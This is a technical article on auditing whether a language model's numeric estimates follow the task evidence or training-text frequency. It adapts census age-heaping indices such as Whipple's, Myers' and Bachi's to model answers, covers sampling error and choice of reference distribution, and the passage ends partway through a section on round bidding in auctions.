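# Detecting When a Language Model's Numbers Come from Training Frequency Rather Than the Task

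## Language model numbers, training frequency and heaping: the background

Language models often answer a request for a number with one of a few familiar values. Suppose a property manager uses an agent, a language model that carries out tasks with files and tools. The manager gives it the invoices from forty past boiler repairs and asks what the next repair will cost. The agent answers 500. A week later, the manager asks about another building, with different invoices, and the agent answers 500 again.

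When a manager gives a language model past invoices and asks how much to budget for a boiler repair, an answer of $500 may be a reasonable rounding of a $487 average. But a model that did not use the invoices could also answer $500, because "500" is very common in its training text. The manager can't tell from a single answer which of these happened, and the figure is useful for planning only if it depends on the invoices.

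Demographers have a similar problem with the ages people report in a census, and they measure it with simple indices. Applying those indices to models requires some background on where a model's numbers come from.

### How a model produces a number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary, in which scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The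 software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Temperature is a setting that divides the scores before the software converts them to probabilities. With the same three scores, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading word's probability to 0.86, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.50. Under greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random.

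These settings affect any tally of a model's answers. If a model gives 500 a probability of 0.30 and 480 a probability of 0.29, and each is a single token, greedy decoding returns 500 every time, and the tally suggests a strong preference for 500 when the model barely favours it over 480. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, warn that a repeated greedy answer does not by itself establish that the probability is concentrated. Raising the temperature does not reliably remove a real preference. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) reports that chat models asked for random numbers kept their favourites, and kept avoiding certain values, even at very high temperatures. Where a higher temperature does spread the answers out, the spread is unrelated to the invoices.

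A number may also take more than one token. Depending on how a given model cuts up text, 500 is one token or three. The probability of a complete answer is then a product, which Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, writes with a final factor for stopping. For a model that writes digits one at a time:

P(17) = P("1") × P("7" after "1") × P(stop after "17")

Without the last factor, the probability of answering 1 would include cases where the model goes on to write 17. Temperature acts at every position in the product, so its effect on a whole number differs from rescaling that number's overall probability once.

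Huang and Liu illustrate how late a number can be settled. When they altered one internal activation in the small open model Qwen3-4B just before it answered, its answer changed from 17 to 15, although both answers began with the same token, "1". Similarly, the invoices in the boiler example might determine the leading 5 while training frequency determines the two zeros.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. Developers first train a model to predict text, using trillions of tokens taken largely from the web. The result is called a base model. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Most people use only tuned models. A preference for a particular number could enter at either stage, and researchers can compare the two versions when a developer has released both.

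### Prior and evidence

A prior is what someone would believe before looking at the case. Evidence here means information in the prompt or the agent's tool results that bears on the right answer. Good estimates often need both, as medical-style test problems show.

In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models problems about a test that catches 90% of true cases and falsely flags 10% of people without the condition. If 100 of 1,000 people have the condition, the test flags 90 of them and also 90 of the 900 healthy people, so someone who tests positive has a 50% chance of having it. That chance is 8.33% if only 1% of people have the condition, and 79.41% if 30% do. Someone who ignored either the base rate or the test result would get most of these problems wrong.

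The same applies to the boiler repair. An estimator who has only two invoices should rely heavily on general knowledge of what such repairs cost, but that knowledge should hardly matter if there are two hundred recent and relevant invoices. So a model is not at fault merely for having a prior that affects its answer.

The problematic prior is the corpus frequency prior, the part of a model's leaning towards an answer that comes from how often that answer appears in its training text. How often an answer appears can be very different from how often it is true. People write "500" when they mean 487 or "a lot", and in the names of races and stock indices. Frequency can't be cleanly separated from knowledge, because text about boiler repairs that often mentions 500 dollars does carry some information about what boiler repairs cost. But if a model leans towards 500 equally strongly for boiler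 repairs, legal fees and delivery distances, that leaning can't be knowledge about any of them.

### Heaping in census ages

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Age Heaping in the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (DHC)* (2023) explains that people who have to guess an age, such as a neighbour's, tend to choose one that ends in 0 or 5. Someone who is 46 may be recorded as 45, and someone who is 49 as 50. The 2020 counts by single year of age therefore spike every five years from 25 to 65. Demographers call this heaping, which means an excess of answers on a few values over what a stated comparison predicts. Digit preference is the related tendency to favour or avoid particular final digits.

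The Bureau measured age heaping with Whipple's index, which is 100 when ages show no preference for a final 0 or 5 and 500 when every age ends in one of them. The index was 105.9 for the whole country, 203.0 for people whose records gave an age but no date of birth, and 100.9 for everyone else. The age-only group made up 4.5% of the household population. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) reports that about 26% of ages in that group had moved to the nearest multiple of 5, against 0.23% among everyone else.

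Here heaping marks the places where people lacked the facts, so it is attractive as a warning sign for models. But it is a limited sign, because it doesn't show whether people used the evidence they had. A neighbour who reports 45 for a man of 46 has made a small error and plainly used what he could see, while a neighbour who reports 45 for everyone in the street has used nothing. Whipple's index counts their answers the same way. In the census, the spikes recur every five years across four decades of age, which suggests that guesses mostly followed real ages. A single giant spike at 45 would have suggested that many people were reporting 45 regardless of age.

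Ages are also an easy case because true ages barely favor multiples of five, so the right comparison is close to an even spread. It is not exactly even, though. When the National Academies applied their measure to independent estimates of the true population, based largely on birth and death records, they still found an apparent 0.14% of rounding in 2020, compared with 1.48% in the census itself. For prices or appointment times, the right comparison can be very far from an even spread.

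### Five explanations for a heaped answer

At least five things could lie behind the agent's 500s, and they have different remedies.

**Corpus frequency.** Numbers in ordinary text are heaped on round values. Woodin, Winter and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English*, extracted 1.7 million numbers from a 100-million-word collection of British English. The number 100 appeared 14,819 times, 99 appeared 881 times and 101 appeared 429 times. Groups of 100 are unlikely to be seventeen times as common in the world as groups of 99. Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, also found peaks at multiples of 10 and 5 across six languages, against a general decline in frequency as numbers grow.

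There is reasonable evidence that skews in how often numbers appear in training data affect a model's answers. In *Benford's Curse*, Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) found that small digits heavily outnumber large ones in an open training corpus. They then set arithmetic problems whose correct answers used all ten digits equally often. Mistral-7B still over-produced small digits, and the skew was even stronger at the first digit it got wrong, so the model may have fallen back on frequent digits when its calculation failed. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on counting the items in a list. Their accuracy was more closely related to how common the correct number was in web text than to how large it was. Training for step-by-step reasoning did not remove effects of this general type, at least at first. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reported that OpenAI's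 o1 decoded a simple cipher with 92% accuracy when the hidden message was a highly probable string and 47% when it was a very improbable one.

**Instruction tuning.** A model's preference for round numbers may come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. Tuning can also reduce the preference: Ansari found that tuned models, unlike their base versions, avoid multiples of 10 when asked for a random number. Tuning can also change how corpus frequency relates to a model's probabilities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) looked at prompts containing two numbers and compared how common each number was in a large open corpus. As the gap in frequency grew, the probabilities fitted the prompt worse in base models and better in tuned ones. Word counts alone are therefore not a reliable guide to a tuned model's habits.

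A model may **round after using the evidence**. Its answer then depends on the invoices, and 487 becomes 500 only at the end. Woodin and colleagues review why people often do this: the exact figure is unnecessary, is unknown or would sound pedantic. Listeners allow for it because "100" can stand for 103, though not the reverse. Whether the rounding does harm depends on its size. A difference of $13 is trivial compared with the ordinary variation between boiler repairs, but if the model also rounds 340 to 500, most of the information is lost.

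Some true values are round by convention. If a contractor charges a flat 500 for a call-out, 500 is correct and 487 is wrong, even though 487 looks more careful. In clock time, 15 and 30 minutes serve as round numbers because they are a quarter and a half of an hour. An index that uses an even spread as its baseline will therefore show severe heaping in an accurate list of meeting times.

The 500 may have come from the prompt through anchoring, the shift of an estimate towards a value the estimator has just seen, even an arbitrary one. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites work that finds anchoring in models across estimation, negotiation and decision tasks. If the agent's instructions require approval for any expense above 500, that limit could pull the estimate towards it. However, using a number from the prompt is not always an error. Jhang gave models the same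 numbers, described either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a figure from a reliable reference source. Only the reliable source gives a model reason to adjust its estimate. Likewise, last year's quote for the same boiler is a better basis for the estimate than the approval limit, which isn't evidence at all.

More thinking time does not seem to reliably protect against anchoring. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), anchoring was the only bias tested that ran in the same direction as in humans, and no amount of extra deliberation changed it. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* also cites a finding that models with low confidence remain susceptible even when their unaided answers are accurate, which would put an estimate from sparse invoices at particular risk.

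These explanations can all be partly true at once. An agent might average the invoices to 487 and then answer 500, even though 490 is closer, because 500 is the more common string. Finding the mechanism inside a model doesn't settle where a preference came from. Huang and Liu traced part of one number preference neuron by neuron but left its origin in training open. Changing the input does help, because the explanations predict different results. The table gives the pure form of each explanation.

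| Explanation | New invoices average 900 | No invoices at all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corpus frequency | Answer stays near 500 or moves too little | 500 is common, typically in the base model too |
| Instruction tuning | Answer stays near 500 or moves too little | 500 is common in the tuned model and rarer in the base model |
| Rounding after using the evidence | Answer moves to about 900 | No special pull towards 500 |
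| Convention | Answer moves to the customary price nearest the new evidence | 500 is common only if such repairs often cost 500 |
| Anchoring | Answer stays near 500 until someone changes the stray 500 in the prompt | 500 fades when the stray 500 goes |

### The order of work

An audit starts with the easiest step, which is to collect many answers and compute an index of heaping. The index means little until the auditor has chosen a reference distribution, the spread of answers that a decision-maker using the evidence well would give. For boiler repair costs, the reference distribution might come from actual bills, including those for round amounts.

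If the model's answers heap more than the reference does, the next step is to measure its preference without the evidence, then restore the evidence and vary it. The second experiment measures the model's evidence sensitivity, which is how much the answer changes when the evidence changes and everything else stays fixed. These two measurements largely distinguish a model that rounds from one that ignores its inputs. Tracing the preference to the training corpus or to tuning is worth doing only afterward, because it is slower and often impossible without access to the training data.

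The last steps are the fix and a retest, which has to repeat the evidence experiment as well as the index. In March 2025 the U.S. Census Bureau (2025) released a file with modified ages for some responses, which gave a more accurate age distribution than the original. That improves a table of population by age, but it can't be used to find out how old a particular person was. A developer could likewise add a little random noise to the agent's estimates, so that 500 came out as 487 one week and 512 the next. The index would improve at once, but the agent would use the invoices no more than before.

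## Computing Whipple's, Myers' and related indices on model answers

The audit starts with a list of numbers, one from each of the agent's replies. Demographers have several ways to compute a heaping score from such a list. Most use only the final digits, and some are the same measurement on a different scale.

### Whipple's index

George Chandler Whipple (1866–1924) compared the number of people who report a multiple of 5 with one-fifth of everyone counted, as Rasul, Nasir and colleagues recount in *Quality of reported ages* (2025). The UN Statistics Division's *Table 1c* uses a definition from the 1921 census of India, which covers ages 23 to 62:

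W = 100 × (people aged 25, 30, 35, ..., 60) ÷ (one-fifth of all people aged 23 to 62)

Whipple's index is W = 500p, where p is the share of answers that end in 0 or 5. With no preference for those digits, p is 0.20 and W is 100.

Pelletier and Spoorenberg write in *Evaluation and Analysis of Age and Sex Structure* that demographers leave out children and old people because other errors distort their ages more than digit preference does. The limits of 23 and 62 also keep a slope in the data from distorting the index. They divide the ages into eight groups of five, from 23–27 to 58–62, each centered on a multiple of 5. If the number of people at each age falls in a straight line across a group, the middle age still has exactly one-fifth of the group.

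Counts of model answers can also fall steadily as the numbers get larger. Suppose a model estimates delivery times and gives 40 answers of 10 days, 39 of 11 days, 38 of 12 days, and so on down to 2 answers of 48 days. This model has no preference for any digit. But an auditor who takes the answers from 10 to 39 gets a Whipple score of 108, because those limits divide the range into groups of five that each start with a multiple of 5, and the smallest number in each group is the most common. With limits of 13 and 42, the score is exactly 100.

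The Statistics Division sorts census scores into five classes:

| Whipple's index | UN class | Share of ages on multiples of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 105 | Highly accurate | Below 21% |
| 105–109.9 | Fairly accurate | 21–22% |
| 110–124.9 | Approximate | 22–25% |
| 125–174.9 | Rough | 25–35% |
| 175 and more | Very rough | 35% and more |

The 2020 U.S. census, at 105.9, was fairly accurate by this standard. Pardeshi (2010), in *Age Heaping and Accuracy of Age Data Collected During a Community Survey*, found that 1,544 of 2,017 people aged 23 to 62 in six Indian villages had a recorded age ending in 0 or 5, which gives a score of 383. Some villagers had told the interviewers to decide their age for them. Class names such as "fairly accurate" make sense only for ages, since an accurate list of prices could score far above 175.

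The Statistics Division does not apply the index to ages calculated from a year of birth, because people may have rounded the year instead. *Method protocol for the evaluation of census population data* (Johnson, Spoorenberg and colleagues, 2022) mentions the 1988 census of the Central African Republic, which has heaps at ages ending in 8 as well as 0 and 5. Someone who rounded their birth year to 1950 would have been 38 in 1988. An agent's arithmetic can also hide heaping. If the agent picks 300, 400 or 500 for a repair and then adds 7% tax, it reports 321, 428 or 535. The auditor should compute the index on the figure before tax, if the agent's working shows it.

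### The rescaled index b and the ABCC index

A scale on which 100 means "none" is awkward to read. *One Size Fits None* (2026) therefore rescales the share of multiples of 5 so that 0 means no excess and 1 means every answer is a multiple of 5; *One Size Fits None* (2026) is a study of investment advice from language models. The formula is:

b = (p − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = (W − 100) ÷ 400

Economic historians use the same quantity upside down. A'Hearn, Baten and Crayen (2009), in *Quantifying Quantitative Literacy*, took age heaping as a sign of weak numeracy, which let them estimate numerical skill in populations that never sat a test. They found that it correlated robustly with literacy where records of both survive. The index that came out of this work is called ABCC, after the initials of the three researchers and of Gregory Clark, as Tollnek and Baten explain in *Age-Heaping-Based Human Capital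 Estimates* (2015). In terms of b:

ABCC = 100 × (1 − b)

Our World in Data's *Historical basic numeracy rates* (2023) describes the result as the share of people who report their age correctly. This interpretation assumes that a share k of people give their exact age and everyone else picks a multiple of 5. One-fifth of the exact ages are multiples of 5, so the share of all reported ages that are multiples of 5 is p = 0.20k + (1 − k). Solving for k gives (1 − p) ÷ 0.80, which is 1 − b.

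The ABCC formula can be applied to a language model's answers, but an ABCC of 14 would not mean that the model worked out 14% of its estimates properly. A model that averages every invoice correctly and then rounds to the nearest 10 has an ABCC of 0. The historians could also check their index against literacy records. An auditor who wants a score for the excess of round answers should report b, which is not interpreted as a measure of ability.

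### Scores below 100

Pelletier and Spoorenberg say that Whipple's index runs from 100 to 500, but it can fall to 0. A score below 100 means that fewer than one in five answers end in 0 or 5. In a large sample over a suitable range, this is also digit preference, in the form of avoidance of 0 and 5.

Ansari asked a tuned version of the small open model Gemma 3 for a random number from 1 to 30, started its reply with "Answer: ", and found that it gave 17 a probability of 1.000. A thousand samples from this model would have a Whipple score of 0, although no set of answers could be more heaped. The rescaled index b would be −0.25, and the ABCC formula would give a meaningless 125. Historians set ABCC to 100 whenever Whipple's index is below 100, which would give this model a perfect score.

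A score near 100 can also result from pooling tasks where the model overuses multiples of 5 with tasks where it avoids them. If 40% of a model's cost estimates are multiples of 5 and none of its random picks are, an equal mixture of the two has p = 0.20 and scores exactly 100. Computing the index separately for each type of task before pooling the results is therefore safer.

### Myers' blended index

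Robert J. Myers' index covers all ten final digits, so it can detect a preference for 7 as easily as one for 0. Simply tallying the final digits and comparing each one's share with 10% would give a biased result. Myers pointed out, in a passage Tollnek and Baten quote, that if a tally starts at age 20, the "leading" digits naturally occur more often than the "following" ones. A population that shrinks with age has more people aged 20 than 29, more aged 30 than 39, and so on, so 0 is the most common final digit even if everyone reports their age correctly.

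Myers' solution was to repeat the tally from ten different starting points, so that every digit gets a turn at leading. For the delivery times above, the steps are:

1. Tally the final digits of all answers from 10 to 39.
2. Repeat this for 11 to 40, 12 to 41 and so on, up to 19 to 48.
3. Add the ten tallies together, which is called blending.
4. Turn the ten totals into percentages.
5. Take each percentage's distance from 10, ignoring the sign, add up the distances and halve the sum.

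The first tally alone has 11.8% of answers ending in 0 and 8.2% ending in 9, which would give an index of 4.9. In the blended tally, every digit totals 630 and the index is 0. Blending removes a straight-line slope completely and most of a gentle curve.

The same procedure can be done more quickly by weighting the answers. An answer of 10 has a weight of 1, and the weight rises by 1 with each number to reach 10 at 19. It stays at 10 through 39, then falls back to 1 at 48. Rodríguez's *Digit Preference* applies similar weights to the 1990 population of the Philippines. In the unweighted tally, 12.6% of people had an age ending in 0 and 8.9% had one ending in 9, and the index was 3.8. Blending lowered the index to 1.9, so about half of the apparent digit preference came from there being fewer people at older ages.

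Pardeshi calculated the blended totals differently, using two sums for each digit. In the Indian villages, 952 people were aged 15, 25, 35 and so on, and 859 remained after leaving out the 15-year-olds. Multiplying the first sum by 6 and the second by 4, then adding the results, gives a blended total of 9,148 for the digit 5, or 29.2% of the total for all digits. The index for the villages was 42.0.

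Myers' index is the smallest percentage of answers that would need a different final digit to make all ten digits equally common. It runs from 0, when the digits are equally common, to 90, when every answer ends in the same digit. Some older figures are twice as large because they were not halved. Johnson and colleagues credit the halving to Roberto Bachi, whose method Myers adopted in 1954, fourteen years after first publishing his own.

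Blending needs data for nine values beyond the basic range. Rodríguez notes that a standard textbook carries its calculation up to age 99, the last age in the table, which amounts to assuming that nobody is older. This assumption hardly matters for people's ages, but it matters much more for a model that scores essays out of 100, where 100 may be a common answer. For such scores, the basic range should be 0 to 89, so that the last tally stops at 98, and the auditor should report the share of 100s separately.

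### Bachi's index and scores for single digits

Bachi, a statistician in Jerusalem, presented his index in 1951 and 1953. It has the same final step as Myers' index but deals with the slope differently. For each digit, Bachi calculated the people whose ages end in that digit as a percentage of everyone in a surrounding age range, then moved the range up by one year and averaged the two percentages. For the digit 0, the ranges could be 25 to 64 and 26 to 65. Their midpoints average 45, as do the ages 30, 40, 50 and 60, so a slope largely cancels out. Johnson and colleagues found that Bachi's original procedure still leaves a tiny error when the population falls in a straight line with age. Pooling the two ranges before dividing removes this error.

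The UN Population Division chose Bachi's index after comparing the main indices on census data. All of them were highly correlated, and Bachi's correlated most strongly with the others. The choice between Myers' and Bachi's indices therefore matters little for model answers. Myers' index is easier to explain, and free software exists for both.

If the excess is split equally between 0 and 5, and the other eight digits are equally common, Bachi's index equals (W − 100) ÷ 5. A Whipple score of 105 then corresponds to 1, a score of 175 to 15 and a score of 500 to 80. Johnson and colleagues give slightly higher values for an excess on only one of the two digits, with a maximum of 90.

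Neither total shows which digits a model prefers. Rasul and colleagues score each digit separately, as ten times its share of the answers, so a score of 1 means no preference. They also add up the ten scores' distances from 1 to get a summary index that runs from 0 to 18. They present it as an improvement on earlier versions of Whipple's index, some of which used ages outside the stated range. They are right to criticize this, but their summary index is exactly one-fifth of Myers' index without blending, so it has the same weakness when counts rise or fall steadily across the range. The ten separate scores are more useful, and an auditor should always print them next to the total.

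### Total variation distance

Myers' index is a special case of a more general measure. The total variation distance between two distributions, P and Q, is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one into the other:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

The sum runs over all possible answers x. Suppose a model answers 400, 500 and 600 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, while a good estimator would give them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and half their sum is 0.4. Matching the estimator would therefore mean moving 40% of the model's total probability from 500 to 400 and 600.

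Without blending, Myers' index is 100 times the total variation distance between the distribution of final digits and an even spread. Whipple's index, W, comes from the same measure with only two categories, multiples of 5 and everything else. If p is the share of answers that are multiples of 5, the distance is |p − 0.20|, or |W − 100| ÷ 500. Merging categories can't increase the distance, so Myers' index without blending is always at least |W − 100| ÷ 5. If a script returns a lower value on the same answers, it has a bug.

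Two invented data sets show how far the scores can diverge. In the first, 445 of 1,000 answers end in 0, 445 end in 5, and the remaining 110 are spread equally over the other eight final digits. In the second, a model asked for a number from 1 to 30 answers 17 every time.

| Measure | 890 of 1,000 on multiples of 5 | Always 17 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share on multiples of 5, p | 0.89 | 0 |
| Whipple's index, 500p | 445 | 0 |
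| Rescaled index, b | 0.86 | −0.25 |
| ABCC, 100(1 − b) | 14 | 125, set to 100 |
| Myers' index without blending | 69 | 90 |
| Total variation distance of final digits | 0.69 | 0.90 |

Whipple's index alone would not flag the second model. Myers' index does, but it cannot detect a preference for particular numbers if their final digits are evenly spread. For example, a model that only ever answers 10, 21, 32, 43, 54, 65, 76, 87, 98 or 9, each equally often, scores 0. The total variation distance over whole answers is 0.90 if all the numbers from 1 to 100 should be equally likely. Testing whole answers is better than testing final digits whenever there are enough data, but the auditor has to specify the distribution the answers should have followed. A uniform distribution is often the wrong choice, as the next section explains for prices and schedules.

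### Sampling error

A small sample can show heaping where there is none. If n answers are independent and each final digit is equally likely, the standard error of Whipple's index is 500 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ n), or 200 ÷ √n. With 100 answers, this is 20 points, so 95% of samples fall between about 61 and 139. About 13% reach 125, where the UN's "rough" class begins. The UN classes suit censuses, which have millions of records.

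An auditor needs about 6,150 answers to distinguish a score of 105 from 100, because the 95% margin of error is then 5 points. Even with that many answers, a model whose true score is 105 would exceed the threshold only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 12,700 answers. Strong heaping is much easier to establish, since a score of 445 from 1,000 independent answers has a 95% interval of roughly 435 to 455.

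These intervals use the normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The approximation fails most visibly at the extremes. If all 50 answers in a sample are multiples of 5, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 500 to 500, whereas an exact binomial interval runs from about 464 to 500.

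Noise affects Myers' index differently. Whipple's index is as likely to land a little below 100 as a little above, so its errors average out. Myers' index adds up distances without their signs, so every chance fluctuation raises it. With 100 independent answers and no preference at all, it averages about 12. For k equally likely categories, the average total variation distance from noise alone is roughly:

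0.4 × √((k − 1) ÷ n)

For ten digits, that makes Myers' index about 3.8 with 1,000 answers and 1.2 with 10,000. Tollnek and Baten call this problem statistical scale dependency. Comparing the Myers scores of two models is therefore unsafe if one has 100 answers and the other 1,000.

The bias persists when there is real heaping. Ansari calculated one small model's probabilities directly and found a total variation distance of 0.7075 from an even spread over 30 numbers. An estimate from 5,000 sampled replies, only about 14% of which were valid answers, was higher, at 0.7280. The simplest safeguard is a simulation in which the auditor draws n random digits with equal probability, computes Myers' index, and repeats this a few thousand times. With 100 answers, only about one simulated score in twenty exceeds 17, so an observed score of 15 is no evidence of a preference.

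### Repeated calls are not separate decisions

All of these calculations assume independent answers, but most audits of models break that assumption. Suppose an auditor asks the model about each of 40 repair jobs 25 times. That produces 1,000 answers from only 40 sets of invoices. If the model answers 500 all 25 times for one job, the auditor has learned a lot about how it answers for that job but very little about how it answers for the others.

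In an extreme case, the model always gives a multiple of 5 for 20 of the jobs and never does for the other 20, so Whipple's index is 250. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of about 235 to 265. Treating the 40 jobs as the sample gives about 173 to 327, which is five times as wide. Only the wider interval accounts for how much the index could change with 40 new jobs.

Statisticians call the mistake pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for its size:

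Design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per task, and ρ measures how similar answers to the same task are, from 0 (no more alike than answers to different tasks) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. In the extreme case above, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 25, so the 1,000 answers are equivalent to 40 independent ones. If ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to 77.

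The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples tasks. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) used one on 100 prompts with 100 replies each. For the repair jobs, the auditor would:

1. Compute the index on the original data.
2. Draw 40 jobs at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Keep all 25 answers to each job drawn, and compute the index again.
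4. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

The software library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this. How much wider the interval becomes depends on the data. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27%. The increase may well be much larger for number preferences, since a model can return the same figure on every call.

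*GYROval* cites a rule of thumb that methods like the bootstrap need about 50 groups and tend to understate the uncertainty with fewer, so 40 jobs is somewhat low. The bootstrap also suits Whipple's index better than Myers', because each resample adds noise that pushes Myers' index up and can make the interval too high. A standard correction is to subtract the difference between the average resampled score and the original score.

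It's usually better to spend the budget on more tasks than on repeated calls. A thousand different tasks with one call each give far more information about heaping across tasks than 40 tasks with 25 calls each. Repeated calls are useful when the auditor wants to know how concentrated the model's answers are on one particular task. For an open model, calculating the probabilities directly removes the sampling error for that task, but it doesn't show how the model answers other tasks.

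Numbers in a single reply can also depend on each other. If a model divides a budget into five percentages that add up to 100, and four of them are multiples of 5, the fifth must be too. The bootstrap should then resample whole replies rather than individual numbers.

### Minutes, cents and narrow ranges

Whipple's index generalises to any set of favoured values. If e is the share of answers that would fall in the set without any preference, and p is the share that does, then:

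Index = 100 × p ÷ e, and b = (p − e) ÷ (1 − e)

For multiples of 5, e is 0.20 and the formulas are the familiar ones. The first index has a maximum of 100 ÷ e, which changes with the set, while b always has a maximum of 1, so b is better for comparing different kinds of rounding.

**Minutes.** Twelve of the 60 minutes in an hour are multiples of 5, so Whipple's index works on clock times without change. But it can't distinguish a preference for quarter-hours from a preference for 10 and 20 past. If the index counts only quarter-hours, e is 4 ÷ 60 and the maximum is 1,500. For durations over an hour, the auditor should first take the remainder after dividing by 60, so that 90 minutes counts as 30.

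Final digits are the wrong thing to count if people or models round to something other than tens. Rodríguez shows this with reported durations of breastfeeding in Bangladesh in 1975–76, using a version of Myers' index with twelve categories, one for each remainder after dividing the months by 12. About 63% of the blended answers were whole years and another 25% were half-years. The index was 70.6 out of a possible 91.7. Most of the popular answers, such as 12, 18, 24 and 36 months, do not end in 0 or 5, so Whipple's index would have missed them. A model that estimates project lengths in months could easily round the same way.

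If a model prices everything at 4.99 or 19.99, its answers in cents score 0 on Whipple's index and 90 on Myers'. If it answers only in whole dollars, converting to cents gives every answer a final 0 and a meaningless Whipple score of 500. The auditor should use the smallest unit that varies in the model's answers. Tallying all 100 endings from .00 to .99 gives more detail but needs more data, because with 1,000 answers, noise alone produces a total variation distance of about 0.13.

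Large amounts have the opposite problem. For boiler repairs, 480 and 500 both end in 0, but 480 keeps much more of the detail in a $487 average. The auditor can compute b separately for multiples of 10, 50 and 100, with e set to 0.10, 0.02 and 0.01 respectively. If a model's unrounded estimates are evenly spread and it rounds them to the nearest 10, its b is 1 for multiples of 10 and about 0.09 for multiples of 100. A model that answers only in hundreds has a b of 1 for all three.

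**Narrow ranges.** On a scale from 0 to 10, three of the eleven possible answers are multiples of 5, so a model that chose evenly among all eleven would have a Whipple score of 136. On a scale from 1 to 7, choosing evenly would give 71. Both deviations from 100 come from the scale rather than the model, and using the correct e for the scale brings both scores back to 100.

With so few options, using final digits has no advantage over using whole answers, and the total variation distance over whole answers is simpler to compute. Its maximum depends on the number of options N, because the distribution of a model that always gives the same answer still overlaps the uniform distribution by 1/N. Ansari therefore divides the distance by 1 − 1/N when comparing ranges. A model that always answers 7 then scores 1 on both a 1–10 and a 1–100 scale, instead of 0.90 and 0.99.

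## Choosing the comparison: prices and schedules where round numbers can be right

An even spread is a fair comparison for ages but often not for prices or meeting times. Auditors rarely know what answers someone who used the evidence well would give, so they need a substitute to compare the model's answers against. They have four practical options, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

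### Four possible references

The simplest comparison is the uniform distribution, in which every allowed answer is equally likely. It is suitable when nothing about the task favours one answer over another, as with a random number or the minute at which a nightly backup starts. It is also close enough for the final digits of a quantity that varies smoothly over a wide range, such as age. It is unsuitable for prices like the contractor's flat 500 call-out fee, where a round number can be the right answer.

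An auditor can instead compare each value's count with those of its neighbours, by fitting a smooth curve through the counts and measuring how far the count at 500 rises above it. The true answers can then cluster around 480 or 2,000 without affecting the result. But a spike at 500 counts as heaping even if 500 is the correct answer, so this method can measure the size of a heap without showing whether it is justified.

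People's decisions on the same task are a fair comparison if the model is supposed to imitate people, for example by standing in for survey respondents. They are also useful when people have good but unwritten reasons for choosing round numbers. They are a poor standard if people round to avoid the effort of calculating.

If the task has a known objective, the auditor can compute the best answer for each case and tally the results. This comes closest to the ideal, but only if the objective is complete. A program that minimises only waiting time might book a dentist's appointment for 10:07, even though a round time is easier for patients to remember.

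### What people do in auctions and markets

*Round Bidding in Auctions* (van Oldeniel, Snyder and Soetevent, 2025) reports that bidders on a platform operating in the Netherlands favour multiples of 5. The study covers 5.3 million bids in 678,449 online auctions of things like event tickets, car waxing and headphones. All bids were in whole euros, so multiples of 5 were 20% of the possible bids, but they made up 31% of the actual ones, a Whipple score of 155.

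The researchers also built a smoothed-neighbour reference from the number of bids at each amount up to 200 euros. Multiples of 5 were 92% more common than ordinary amounts, meaning those that are neither a multiple of 5 nor next to one. Amounts one euro above a multiple of 5 were 31% more common than ordinary amounts, and those one euro below were 37% less common.

The spikes pull the fitted curve upwards, which hides part of the excess. When van Oldeniel and colleagues refitted the curve without the multiples of 5 and their immediate neighbours, nearly all the estimates grew. They kept the smaller estimates as their main results because rounding may also draw bids away from the amounts that remained in the fit.

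The human share of 31% is a poor target for a bidding agent, because people who won with round bids tended to overpay. The platform sold the same items repeatedly, so the researchers could compare each winning bid with the item's average price. Winning bids of 50 euros were 3.20 euros above average, compared with 1.48 euros for winning bids of 51. With other factors held constant, round winning bids were about one to two euros higher than ordinary ones. Bidders also made fewer round bids as they gained experience.

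For the 100 most frequently auctioned items worth more than 10 euros, the researchers estimated a model with computed best bids. Most winning bids came in the last five seconds, too late for anyone to respond, so each bidder was in effect making a single sealed bid. A bidder who wins by bidding an item's full value gains nothing, so the best bid is below that value. Suppose a bidder values headphones at 46 euros and has one rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 60 euros. If both calculate correctly, the best bid is 23 euros. Even a round value leads to a round bid only if the reduction is also round.

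In the model, some bidders then rounded their computed bids to a multiple of 5. The median estimate was that 21% of bidders do this and lose about 9% of their expected gain as a result.

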